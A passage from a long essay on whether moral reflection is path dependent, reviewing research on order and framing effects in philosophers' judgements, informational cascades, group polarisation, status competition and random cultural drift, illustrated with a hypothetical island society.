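The order of the cases still affected participants' ratings. On a scale where 7 is the worst rating, they gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They rated Push and Switch the same 24% of the time if Switch came first and 45% if it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

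Reflection did change people's answers. Among those told to reflect, 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect of order. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues, or who said they had already held a stable opinion, showed order effects at least as large as other philosophers did. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same if Switch came first and 56% if it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had enough participants overall for at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and others in how much order shifted their ratings.

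Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky option when the question described the results in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when it described the same results in terms of lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Answers were closer to an even split for whichever wording came second. Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions different, but that difference should have had the same effect whether a wording came first or second.

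The philosopher Regina Rini finds it puzzling that experts show order effects. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out whether people may ignore distant poverty while saving a drowning child in front of them, because he has been answering that question for decades. Rini suspects that the philosophers who changed their answers had never settled on a view, which would do little harm as long as they didn't rely on those intuitions in their work. Schwitzgebel replies that the people who claimed to have stable views were swayed as much as the others. Rini doubts that a survey question about "stable" opinions picks out the right people, since few professionals like to call their opinions unstable.

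Schwitzgebel accepts that two studies are not decisive and that most philosophers may not be susceptible to this particular effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later research confirmed the findings.

### Learning along the way

Order effects aren't always mistakes. Someone who sees a person smile and then frown has different evidence from someone who sees the frown first. Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that a ban on every kind of order-sensitive judgement would also rule out perception, memory, testimony and careful deliberation.

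They also separate *updating effects*, which appear in answers that people give along the way, from *genuine ordering effects*, which remain after everyone has seen all the cases. Suppose Anna sees Push first and condemns it. She concludes that nobody should kill one person to save five, so she condemns flipping the switch too. Ben sees Switch first and approves of it. Then he sees Push and reaches the same conclusion as Anna, but he has already recorded his approval of Switch. A researcher would record a large order effect, even though Anna and Ben now agree about both cases.

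Path dependence concerns where people end up, so an updating effect is not evidence of it. Schwitzgebel thinks professional philosophers probably learned little from a brief look at trolley cases. He also points out that participants considered the doctrine of double effect after seeing all the cases, so the gap between 62% and 46% is a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition.

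But he and Cushman failed to replicate this result. In their second study, 59% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first. The questionnaire had changed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to rule out an effect as large as before. Still, the evidence that order changes what philosophers say along the way is much better than the evidence that it changes what they believe at the end.

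### How much the effects matter

Demaree-Cotton argues that most effects of this kind are too small to show that moral intuitions are unreliable. In one experiment she discusses, a man called Nick lies to a buyer about whether his car is likely to break down. Of the participants who considered a stranger as the buyer first and a friend last, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who considered them in the reverse order. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she estimates that 78 people in 100 would have given the same answer in either order.

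Across the significant order and wording effects she found, an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer either way, with figures ranging from 60% to 96%. She suggests that 80% is good enough for people to trust an intuition until they find a reason not to. She also expects smaller effects on everyday moral questions, because research outside ethics has found that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. No rewording is likely to persuade anyone that torturing a child is fine, but trolley cases are strange and it is hard to see what the right answer is.

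The difference between the two percentages may understate the problem, though. If 30 people in 100 would switch from yes to no and 20 would switch from no to yes, the total moves by only 10 percentage points, even though half of them would switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers can't measure these effects accurately just by comparing different groups. They tested the same people under different framings and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

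Framing may also change how confident people are in a verdict without changing the verdict itself. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. It also matters for path dependence, because even a careful reasoner may resolve a contradiction differently if framing has changed her confidence in each claim.

Moral arguments often depend on several intuitions. If a conclusion needs five, and each has an independent 80% chance of staying the same under another framing, the chance that all five stay the same is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten, it is about 11%. The influences on real intuitions may not be independent, and Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how they combine. But a level of reliability that seems fine for a single judgement could be quite poor for a moral theory built on many.

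### From minutes to years

A survey that takes a few minutes can't show that an influence lasts. Horne and Livengood doubt that seeing two cases in a certain order would have any long-term effect on a philosopher's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He thinks philosophers' opinions are unstable and lean different ways on different occasions. If so, years of reflection could be noisy without being path dependent, because many of these passing influences would cancel out. An early judgement has lasting effects only if people base something on it, such as a principle or a published theory, before it fades.

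The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that this may have happened in the trolley literature. In a case called Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced this case alongside Switch, and many moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley in both. Otsuka wonders whether they would have thought the opposite about Loop if they had first seen a looping case alongside one like Push.

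A later experiment by Liao and colleagues, included in Demaree-Cotton's survey, fits this suggestion. Among participants who first considered a case like Push, 56% denied that diverting the trolley in Loop was permissible, compared with 34% of those who first considered Switch. However, in a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached.

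Early judgements can also affect which questions people consider next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated a program that learns someone's moral views, for example about which of two patients should get a kidney, by using their earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. When the simulated person's values changed drastically after the first few questions and there were many features to consider, this method worked no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse, because the program still relied on the old answers. With few features, one version of the program recovered well. Someone who chooses each book based on what the last one convinced her of might have similar trouble if the first book misled her.

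### Reasons that come afterwards

People also look for reasons to support what they already think. Reasoning is *motivated* when wanting a certain conclusion affects how someone looks for and weighs evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that such people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But what they want affects which memories come to mind and which standards of evidence they apply. An islander who expects to inherit a large farm might look very hard for flaws in an argument against inheritance, and she might honestly find some.

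Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis (2017) use *rationalisation* for cases in which something with little bearing on the truth draws a person to a conclusion and then influences their search for reasons. It doesn't require a personal stake, since the order of two trolley cases could have this effect on someone who doesn't care which answer is right. Rationalisation can also lead people to a true principle, which they may even defend with good arguments.

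Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tested whether people would defend moral positions they had not taken. After participants filled in a paper survey of their moral opinions, the researchers used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements on the form, so that people who had agreed with a claim now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. They then asked participants to explain their answers. Most participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. This failure to notice a switch in one's own answer is called *choice blindness*. Some participants may have had only weak opinions, or may have gone along with the form to avoid an awkward conversation, but their arguments for the reversed positions could not have been their reasons for the original answers.

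A defence like this can turn into a premise. Suppose an islander called Mara hears about Switch before Push at school. She approves of flipping the switch and condemns pushing the man. When her teacher asks what the difference is, she comes up with the doctrine of double effect. A few years later, she has forgotten how she arrived at it and thinks of it as one of her principles.

As an adult, Mara sits on a committee that must decide whether doctors may give dying patients painkillers that will also shorten their lives, and whether doctors may kill such patients outright to end their pain. She has no firm opinion about either, so she applies the doctrine and votes to allow the painkillers but forbid the killing. She counts these votes as further support for the doctrine, because it now explains her views about medicine as well as trolleys. Her classmate Jon heard about Push first, treated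 the two trolley cases alike, and never felt any need for the doctrine. He sees no important difference between the two medical practices and votes to allow both.

Hearing the trolley cases again in the opposite order probably wouldn't bring Mara and Jon into agreement now. Mara might waver about Switch, but she has other judgements that seem to support the doctrine. Neither could trace their disagreement about medicine to a lesson at school.

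There is good experimental evidence that order could affect what Mara says about the trolley cases, but mixed evidence that this would lead her to a different principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's questionnaires ended after asking about principles, so they didn't test whether people go on to apply such principles to new questions.

It is also unclear what Mara did wrong. When Schwitzgebel presented the 2012 findings, Jeremy Pierce objected that looking for a principle that fits one's judgements about cases can be a good way to do ethics. Doing so is part of how people reach reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem was the judgements themselves, which had shifted because of something the philosophers would not have accepted as a reason. Mara can't detect this by checking her principle against her judgements, because the two fit well.

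### Whether skill in argument makes it worse

In the 2012 results, only the philosophers' views about double effect changed to match their judgements about the trolley cases. Schwitzgebel takes the results to suggest that philosophical skill in cases like these is largely skill at finding principles to justify judgements that have the same causes as everyone else's.

The second study gives this idea some support. Participants considered whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better or worse. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had seen Drop said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push, where the harm involves physical contact. Non-philosophers showed no clear difference. But for the doctrine of double effect, the pattern was closer to the reverse. Non-philosophers endorsed it more often after Push (60%) than after Drop (50%), while the difference among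 philosophers was smaller and not statistically significant (63% and 57%).

If skill in moral argument generally improved people's values, one might also expect it to improve their behaviour. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, report that professional ethicists behave no better on average than other professors. That counts against a large benefit from expertise. But ethicists also behave no worse, whereas one might expect worse behaviour if they were using their skill to excuse themselves.

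Philosophers also seem to reason better than most people in some respects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own experiments, the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgements about them about as much as it affected other people's. So skill in argument doesn't seem to make someone's first reactions any more stable.

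Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers did not notice that the doctrine of double effect was relevant to the trolley cases, so they had no reason to make their views on the two consistent. Someone who sees such connections can use a good principle to correct a bad judgement. But she can also choose a principle because it fits a bad judgement, and the more consistently she then applies it, the more the mistake can spread to other questions.

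How far a skilled reasoner can go wrong depends partly on the arguments she uses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in his essay *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025) that we judge a style of thinking by how hard it is to use it to defend whatever one has already decided. Appeals to enormous benefits in the distant future do badly by this standard, because a clever person can claim such benefits for almost any policy. So skill seems most likely to be harmful when people use arguments this flexible and have little opportunity to check the results.

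Warning people about order effects might help. Aaron Maltais asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if philosophers learned about these effects and then had a chance to revise their answers. Schwitzgebel did not know. He thought the warning might well reduce the effects, but might also increase them by making people keener to be consistent. Even if their answers then stopped changing, the philosophers might have settled on the wrong ones.

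## How groups change the values of those who deliberate

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered questionnaires alone, but people mostly work out their values with other people. They hear each other's arguments, notice who agrees with whom, and care what their friends think of them. This can correct mistakes, since each person can draw on what everyone else knows. It can also lead a group to a view that few of its members would have reached alone, for reasons that have little to do with whether the view is right.

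### Informational cascades

Suppose the islanders want to know whether children do better in common nurseries or with their own parents, and at first they think both answers are equally likely. Each islander makes one private observation, perhaps by spending a month in a nursery, which has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. The islanders then take turns announcing only their verdicts at an assembly. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own observation.

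- The first speaker saw children doing better in the nursery, so she favours nurseries.
- The second speaker saw the same thing and agrees. If he had seen the opposite, his evidence would have been balanced and he would have said so. Everyone can therefore work out what both speakers saw.
- The third speaker saw children doing better with their parents. But she can infer that two people saw the opposite, so the balance of evidence still gives nurseries a 70% chance of being better. She favours nurseries too.
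- The fourth speaker realises that the third would have favoured nurseries whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

This is an *informational cascade*, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. A hundred islanders could all reason soundly from what they had heard and still agree based on only two observations, even if the other 98 all saw the opposite.

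The first two speakers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. The rest of the time they disagree, so their answers cancel out and the next two speakers start afresh. So about 16% of cascades (9/58) settle on the wrong answer. If all hundred islanders had instead described what they saw and gone with the majority of observations, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

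Cascades are fragile if people share their evidence. If two islanders described contrary observations late in the meeting, these would cancel out the observations of the first two speakers, and the next person would have a reason to use her own observation again. But if nobody does this, the record will show only a unanimous vote, which a later generation could easily mistake for a hundred independent judgements.

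The example concerns a factual question, but people can also treat each other's moral verdicts as evidence. A moral realist might think that her neighbours recognise moral truths about as well as she does. An idealising subjectivist might reason that if people much like her came to approve of something after thinking about it, she probably would too. Both should be wary of treating each verdict as an independent piece of evidence.

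### Running history more than once

Researchers can test for path dependence in groups by randomly dividing participants into separate "worlds" and letting them see only what others in their own world have done.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unfamiliar songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest into eight "worlds", and these participants also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

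The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they arranged the songs randomly in a grid. The second time, they showed people in the eight worlds a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

In both versions, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were larger in the second version. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

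Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have found a clear set of favourites and could probably have explained why they were good. They would have had to compare it with a second world to learn that their explanation was partly wrong.

As the researchers point out, social influence outside the experiment is probably stronger than a download count, because it includes advertising, critics and conversation. But the differences between worlds might have shrunk if the experiment had continued. In a 2019 reanalysis, Arnout van de Rijt found that the eight worlds were converging towards the choices of the independent listeners. Each time someone downloaded an unpopular song because they liked it, its count rose and more people noticed it. The songs would then be less like the first Pólya urn and more like the second, where each draw corrects the balance.

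Downloading a song is also very different from adopting a value. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, used the same kind of design to study political and cultural opinions. They divided equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans into ten worlds and chose 20 statements on which people had little existing opinion, such as those about robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far, while those in the other two could not.

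In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, seeing this information more than doubled the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap in agreement rose from 10 percentage points to 29. For others it rose from 8 points to 21.

Which party took which side varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The parties had a 49% chance of swapping sides on an issue between any two of the eight worlds, so knowing their sides in one did not help predict them in the other. Views on issues with no obvious connection also clustered by party. In one world, most Republicans favoured the statements about great books and petrol engines, while most Democrats favoured those about robot lawyers and licensed jurors. Participants there might have attributed this to deep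 differences between conservatives and liberals, but that explanation would have failed in another world.

The first ten people to respond to each statement had a large effect. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the later gap much less well, with a correlation of 0.18 (the paper elsewhere gives 0.43, which would still be lower).

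The second experiment, with 2,310 participants, reduced the influence of others, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Before giving their own opinions, participants had to choose the best explanation for their party's position and then compete for a $100 prize by predicting which party would agree more. The independent worlds now predicted the outcome better than the first ten people did, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.42. Macy and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks drew attention to the content of the statements and away from what earlier participants had said. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it gives some reason to hope that thinking about an issue makes people less likely to follow the crowd.

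Unlike the songs, the opinions showed no sign of converging between worlds. This may be because the researchers showed participants only which party was more in favor, so one person disagreeing with their party usually didn't change what the next participant saw. The researchers argue that this is realistic, because people often know which party supports a policy but not by how much. They accept that the worlds might have converged if the experiment had gone on indefinitely.

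The participants never discussed the questions with each other, and they were reminded of their party when asked for their opinions. Some may have simply been siding with their party. Macy and colleagues don't claim that long-standing disagreements, such as those over reproductive rights, arose this way. But a long reflection would presumably raise many questions as new to people as robot lawyers were to these participants. On such questions, people's views could depend a lot on who happened to speak first and which group that person belonged to.

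### Why discussion can make a group more extreme

Giving reasons should help prevent cascades, since people then share more than their verdicts. However, discussion can cause a different problem, *group polarisation*, in which members end up further in the direction they already leaned. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *The Paradox of Polarization* (2019) notes, in a discussion of social media, that social scientists have long known about this.

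One cause is a skewed pool of arguments. Suppose there are 30 equally strong arguments about common upbringing, 15 on each side, and each should multiply a person's odds by 1.5 in the direction it supports. Five islanders who lean in favour meet to discuss it. Each knows two arguments for it and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. Without any arguments, each would be at even odds, so each begins the discussion 60% confident that common upbringing is better.

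After they have told each other everything they know, all five have heard ten arguments for common upbringing and five against. Their confidence that it is better should now be about 88%. Five islanders who lean the other way talk next door, and their confidence falls from 40% to 12%. Everyone in both rooms has correctly weighed everything they heard. If the two groups had met, they would all have ended up at 50%.

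The other cause is *social comparison*, which doesn't require anyone to hear a new argument. Suppose members of a group admire devotion to the common good, and each thinks she is slightly more devoted than average. When they compare positions, some find they are only average. They move a little further to rise above the average, which raises it and gives others a reason to move too.

A group's membership can also change over time. If moderates find the new position uncomfortable and leave, the group's average view becomes more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind. Those who remain then hear fewer moderate arguments.

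In 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported a study of group polarisation in Colorado in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They assembled small groups, each made up entirely of people from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach agreement on each. Participants gave their individual opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

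Discussion made the liberal groups more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative on all three issues. It also reduced the variety of opinion within groups and widened the gap between the two cities. These changes appeared in the anonymous answers, so people weren't just performing for the rest of the group. But the study doesn't show how much of the change came from new arguments and how much from wanting to match the others.

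### When discussion does not polarise

James Fishkin and his colleagues have found a very different pattern in *deliberative polls*, which bring together a broad sample of the public to discuss policy. At America in One Room in 2019, a national sample of registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues, including immigration and health care. They read briefing materials with arguments on each side, talked in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. At the end, they filled in private questionnaires and did not have to agree on anything.

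Democrats and Republicans who deliberated moved closer together on many of the issues that had most divided them and came to dislike each other less. A comparison group that answered the same questions without deliberating did not show the same changes.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin and colleagues looked for similar problems across many deliberative polls. They tested whether members of small groups became more alike in their views, whether groups moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether opinion moved towards the views of socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these, and if anything, groups became slightly more moderate.

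These findings don't contradict the Colorado study, because several conditions differ. The Colorado groups were like-minded, while deliberative polls mix people who disagree. Organisers also supply arguments participants might not have thought of, and moderators try to stop a few confident people from doing all the talking. The polls ask for private opinions and don't require a group decision, which removes some of the pressure to conform.

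The numerical example suggests that the mix of people matters a great deal, because two groups that lean in opposite directions can have a balanced discussion if they are combined. Good briefing materials could have much the same effect even in a like-minded group. But deliberative polls change all these conditions at once, so we can't work out how much each one contributes by comparing the polls with the Colorado study.

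Moderation also doesn't show that a discussion went well. If nearly everyone in a society shares a prejudice, a representative sample will share it too. A deliberative poll held on the island in year 500 might include nobody who had ever lived in a family. The organisers could add a briefing paper on the founders' views, but they would have to decide which of those views deserved consideration. So a mixed group protects people best against errors that only some of them make.

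Deliberative polls also last only a weekend, and participants then go home to friends who mostly agree with them. The long reflection would last for centuries, and even if every official assembly were well balanced, people might form many of their values in private conversation. Keeping some groups separate could at least reveal when a result depends on who took part.

### Competing to look good

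Social comparison can continue long after a meeting ends. People admire those who show commitment to a group's values, so everyone has an incentive to show a little more than their neighbours. On the island, where people prize equality, one couple might leave their baby in the common nursery for a week to show that they don't think their child is special. Others admire them and do the same. Once a week is normal, a couple who want to stand out have to leave their baby for longer, perhaps a month.

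After a few decades, parents who keep their children at home seem selfish, and people who grew up in the nurseries sincerely believe they are. The first couple wanted admiration and may have had no view about how others should raise children, but their grandchildren value communal upbringing for its own sake.

This could happen with almost any value, because cultures differ in what they admire. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people often succeed in decades-long careers that would have made no sense to their distant ancestors, to gain prestige in their local culture. If so, the desire for status could stay the same while the values it encourages change completely.

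People can gain status through their group as well as within it. A New Statesman (2021) review of Will Storr's *The Status Game* retells a story from the writer Laurie Lee, who was so poor as a child that he lived on cabbage, but who felt like a centurion when he and his friends looked at a map of the British Empire. People who draw self-respect from their group have a reason to resist any argument that its achievements were wrong. Wendell and Tatalovich (2023) argue in *Status politics is the origin of morality policy* that conflicts over status lead to disputes about moral legislation. They think this happens most often with ideas of sanctity, because these provoke disgust.

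There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for cascades or group polarisation. Nobody has rerun a society's moral history without the rewards for virtue. Almost any behaviour, including modesty and anonymous giving, can also be explained as a search for status, so the explanation is useful only if it makes specific predictions. It might predict, for instance, that people express stricter moral views in front of an audience they want to impress, or that values change faster where people can easily see each other's displays.

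### Whether reflection would continue the contest

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and the risks of AI, thinks this is a serious problem for plans that rely on reflection. In his 2021 essay *Morality is Scary*, which draws on Storr's book, he argued that such plans assume people are unsure of their values and want to reason their way to better ones. He thinks that describes moral philosophers and some of his readers, but not most people, whose moralities come largely from competing for status within their groups. Working out where those moralities lead may just continue the competition.

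Yudkowsky's improved conditions might not prevent this. Someone who knew more and thought faster could also compete more effectively. People often wish they were more like those their group admires, so making them "more the people they wished they were" could lead to stricter versions of the same values. Growing up farther together would give them more time to compete.

Dai adds in a later comment that the problem is hard even to discuss, because people who admit to holding a moral view for the sake of status will lose status by admitting it. He thinks we may need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on philosophical questions, and that the solution would have to convince everyone.

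One reply is that the origin of a value doesn't settle whether it is good. Suppose a man first gives to a hospital because he wants his neighbours to admire him, then meets the patients and comes to care about them. It would be odd to call his concern a mistake because of how it began. Morality also helps people to cooperate, so competition for status is at most part of its history. This reply shows that values that grow out of a wish for status can be good, but we would still need some way to tell the hospital donor from the couple who gave up their baby.

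Another reply is that people want status and use moral displays to get it. If so, good reflection would reveal what they actually care about. For a man who gives only to impress others, that would be admiration. This reply works less well for his children, who may value giving for its own sake. And even if reflection did reveal a widespread desire for status, people couldn't all outrank each other, though they might not need to. According to Ethical Systems' *The Status Game Doesn't Have to Be Zero-Sum*, Storr himself thinks one person can gain status without another losing it. For example, the best gardener on the island and the best singer can both be proud of themselves.

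The most practical response is to change what earns status. Scientists compete for prestige too, and a doctor who shows that washing hands saves lives may become famous for it. A community could similarly admire people who find flaws in their own arguments or change their minds for good reasons. This seems more realistic than asking people to stop caring what others think. But moral questions rarely have a test as clear as a fall in deaths, so people may learn to look careful and open-minded without being so.

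Dai also warns, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that starting a movement to solve problems like this one could produce a group whose identities, jobs and social standing depend on believing that they have good solutions. The same could happen to the people in charge of a long reflection. After a few generations, an islander who had built her career on the assembly's method of moral inquiry would have a lot to lose if someone showed that the method didn't work.

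## Value drift across generations

None of the island's founders would live through more than a small part of its 500 years of reflection. Each generation has to learn its values from earlier ones, and small differences between what adults believe and what children learn could add up. The islanders' values could end up far from the founders' even if no islander ever changed their own values.

### Telling drift from other kinds of change

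No reason or decision directs value drift, and its simplest cause is chance. For example, parents' special love for their own children could fade on an island if children copy whichever adults are around and the most imitated adults happen to care less about family. The archaeologist Shennan (2008) describes this kind of change as the cultural equivalent of genetic drift, in which a practice becomes more or less common essentially by chance, without anyone preferring it.

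The same love could also fade in other ways:

- *Selection.* Households that share childcare might raise more children or attract more newcomers than other households, so their attitudes spread. Nobody has to decide on this, but unlike chance it consistently favours attitudes with certain effects.
- *Response to new circumstances.* An epidemic leaves hundreds of orphans, and islanders who have always wanted every child to have a carer set up common nurseries. They care about the same things as before and might close the nurseries once there are fewer orphans.
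- *Reasoned change.* The assembly debates the family, and people find the case against it convincing.

A response to new circumstances can turn into value drift. When longer working hours wore away the bond between parents and children on the island, the parents were at first only responding to the change in hours. If the hours later became shorter and the bond did not come back, the islanders' values would have drifted. This drift can continue in one direction because longer hours push every generation the same way.

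### A model of random copying

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) uses a model from genetics to study how much chance alone could change a culture. In the model, every generation has *N* people, each with one variant of something, such as a first name or a style of pottery. Each person copies someone picked at random from the previous generation or, occasionally, invents a new variant.

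Suppose for now that there are no inventions, and that the islanders are evenly split between favouring family upbringing and favouring common nurseries. The expected split in the next generation is also even, but the actual split might by chance be 51 to 49. The generation after that copies from the new split, and nothing pulls it back towards the old one. In the Pólya urn, every ball stays in the urn, so each new draw changes the mix less and the mix settles down. Here each generation completely replaces the last, so the split keeps moving until everyone holds the same view.

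A view's chance of taking over equals its starting share. After enough generations of copying, everyone's view comes from a single person in the first generation, and each person in that generation is equally likely to be that person. So a view that 30% of the first generation held has a 30% chance of taking over, however good or bad it is.

Chance usually takes a very long time to make one view universal. When two views start out equally common among *N* people, it takes an average of about 2*N* ln 2, or 1.39*N*, generations for everyone to hold the same one. That is about 139 generations for 100 people. For 10,000 islanders it is about 14,000 generations, or 350,000 years at 25 years each. Over the island's 500 years, the split would typically move by only about two percentage points, so chance could not have led the islanders to abolish the family if they copied each other this evenly.

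But some people are copied more than others. Suppose 50 randomly chosen islanders become teachers in each generation, and every child copies one of them. The population then drifts almost as if it had 50 members, and after 20 generations the split has typically moved by about 29 percentage points. So chance matters much more in a society where a few people have most of the influence, however large that society is.

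Invention maintains some variety. In the full model, if each of N people has a probability μ of inventing a new variant, the chance that two random people share a variant settles at about 1/(1 + 2*N*μ). With an average of one invention per generation in the whole population, this is one in three. Most new variants soon disappear and a few become extremely popular, but nobody can predict which.

Bentley and colleagues found this pattern, with a few very common variants and many rare ones, in American first names, patent citations, and the decoration of pottery from a German valley between about 5300 and 4850 BC. They concluded that people often make cultural choices without regard to the merits of the options. This now looks doubtful, at least for pottery, because Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that random copying did not adequately describe how the frequency of decorations changed over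 time in early Neolithic Central Europe.

People could have reasons for their choices even if the fit were good. One couple names a daughter after her grandmother, and another avoids the name because of a disliked cousin. Each couple has a reason, but such reasons have little to do with the name itself and roughly cancel out across the country. Values could drift in a similar way even if everyone felt they had good grounds for their own.

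The model is therefore most useful as a baseline for identifying changes that need a special explanation. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that it explained most of the variation in the popularity of American dog breeds over 50 years, except for certain breeds whose popularity changed dramatically. A smooth rise may not need a special explanation, because *Words as alleles* shows that random copying can produce the S-shaped curve typical of language change, in which a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A moral view that spread like this might seem to be gradually winning people over by good argument, but the curve alone would be poor evidence of that.

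The model also leaves out most of what is distinctive about values. People prefer some values to others, follow majorities and people they admire, and notice when their values conflict. Someone who gives up a belief in natural slavery will probably have to give up other beliefs too, whereas a potter can change one decoration without changing the rest.

### Free and anchored drift

The random walk that earlier described two people reflecting can also describe a society's position on some question. If each generation moves that position one step up or down at random, its typical distance from the start (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of generations. The distance is 10 steps after 100 generations and 20 steps after 400, which is roughly the 10,000 years that MacAskill suggested for the long reflection.

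Now suppose that each generation also looks back at the founders' values and corrects 10% of the accumulated difference before taking its own random step. If *v* is the variance, it settles where

$v = 0.9^2 v + 1$

which gives *v* ≈ 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 2.3 steps. The society gets close to this limit within ten generations and stays there.

Correction matters even more if something pushes every generation in the same direction, as longer working hours did on the island. A push of half a step per generation would move a society 50 steps in 100 generations without correction, but only 5 steps with the 10% correction, on top of any random movement. But the same correction would also hold back a society that was steadily learning something its founders did not know.

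All of this assumes a fixed reference point. If each generation compares itself only with its parents, it can't notice how far the society has moved in total. Written records help, but people reinterpret them. Suppose the islanders' reading of the founders' charter also moves at random, by a fifth of a step per generation. After 400 generations, their reading would typically be four steps from the original meaning, and their values would have moved with it.

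### People changing their minds and people being replaced

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Many adults may have changed their minds. The decline may also reflect *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place.

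Cohort replacement can change a country's values quite quickly. Suppose that 40% of adults of every age accept some practice, that adulthood lasts 60 years, and that from now on 80% of those who turn 18 accept it. Acceptance then rises by two-thirds of a percentage point per year and reaches 60% after 30 years, even though no individual has changed their mind.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested how often adults change their views permanently. They used 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years. If people who change their answers really have new views, their second answer should predict their third much better than their first does. If they are only wavering, or answered wrongly by mistake, the first two answers should predict the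 third equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 40% of the measures. On most measures, they estimate that less than 1% of people changed permanently within two years. For instance, 2,259 people were asked three times whether abortion should be legal after rape, and 257 changed their answer the second time. If all 257 had been wavering, about half (129) would have given their new answer again the third time. Instead, 147 did, which is only 18 more. The number of lasting changes is probably about twice that, because some of the people who changed permanently are among the 129, but it is still less than 2% of the sample.

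Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions about them showed some lasting change, while prominent politicians were also changing their positions. Views on legalising marijuana were also shifting quickly, but mainly through cohort replacement. On some other questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

These results probably understate how much adults change. The method largely misses shifts that move everyone in the same direction, and small rates add up. If a different 1% of people changed their minds every two years, a fifth would have changed after 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that people's values change after major life events. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports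 broad agreement in the field that lasting change in most attitudes and values is uncommon in adulthood, though people sometimes change a great deal.

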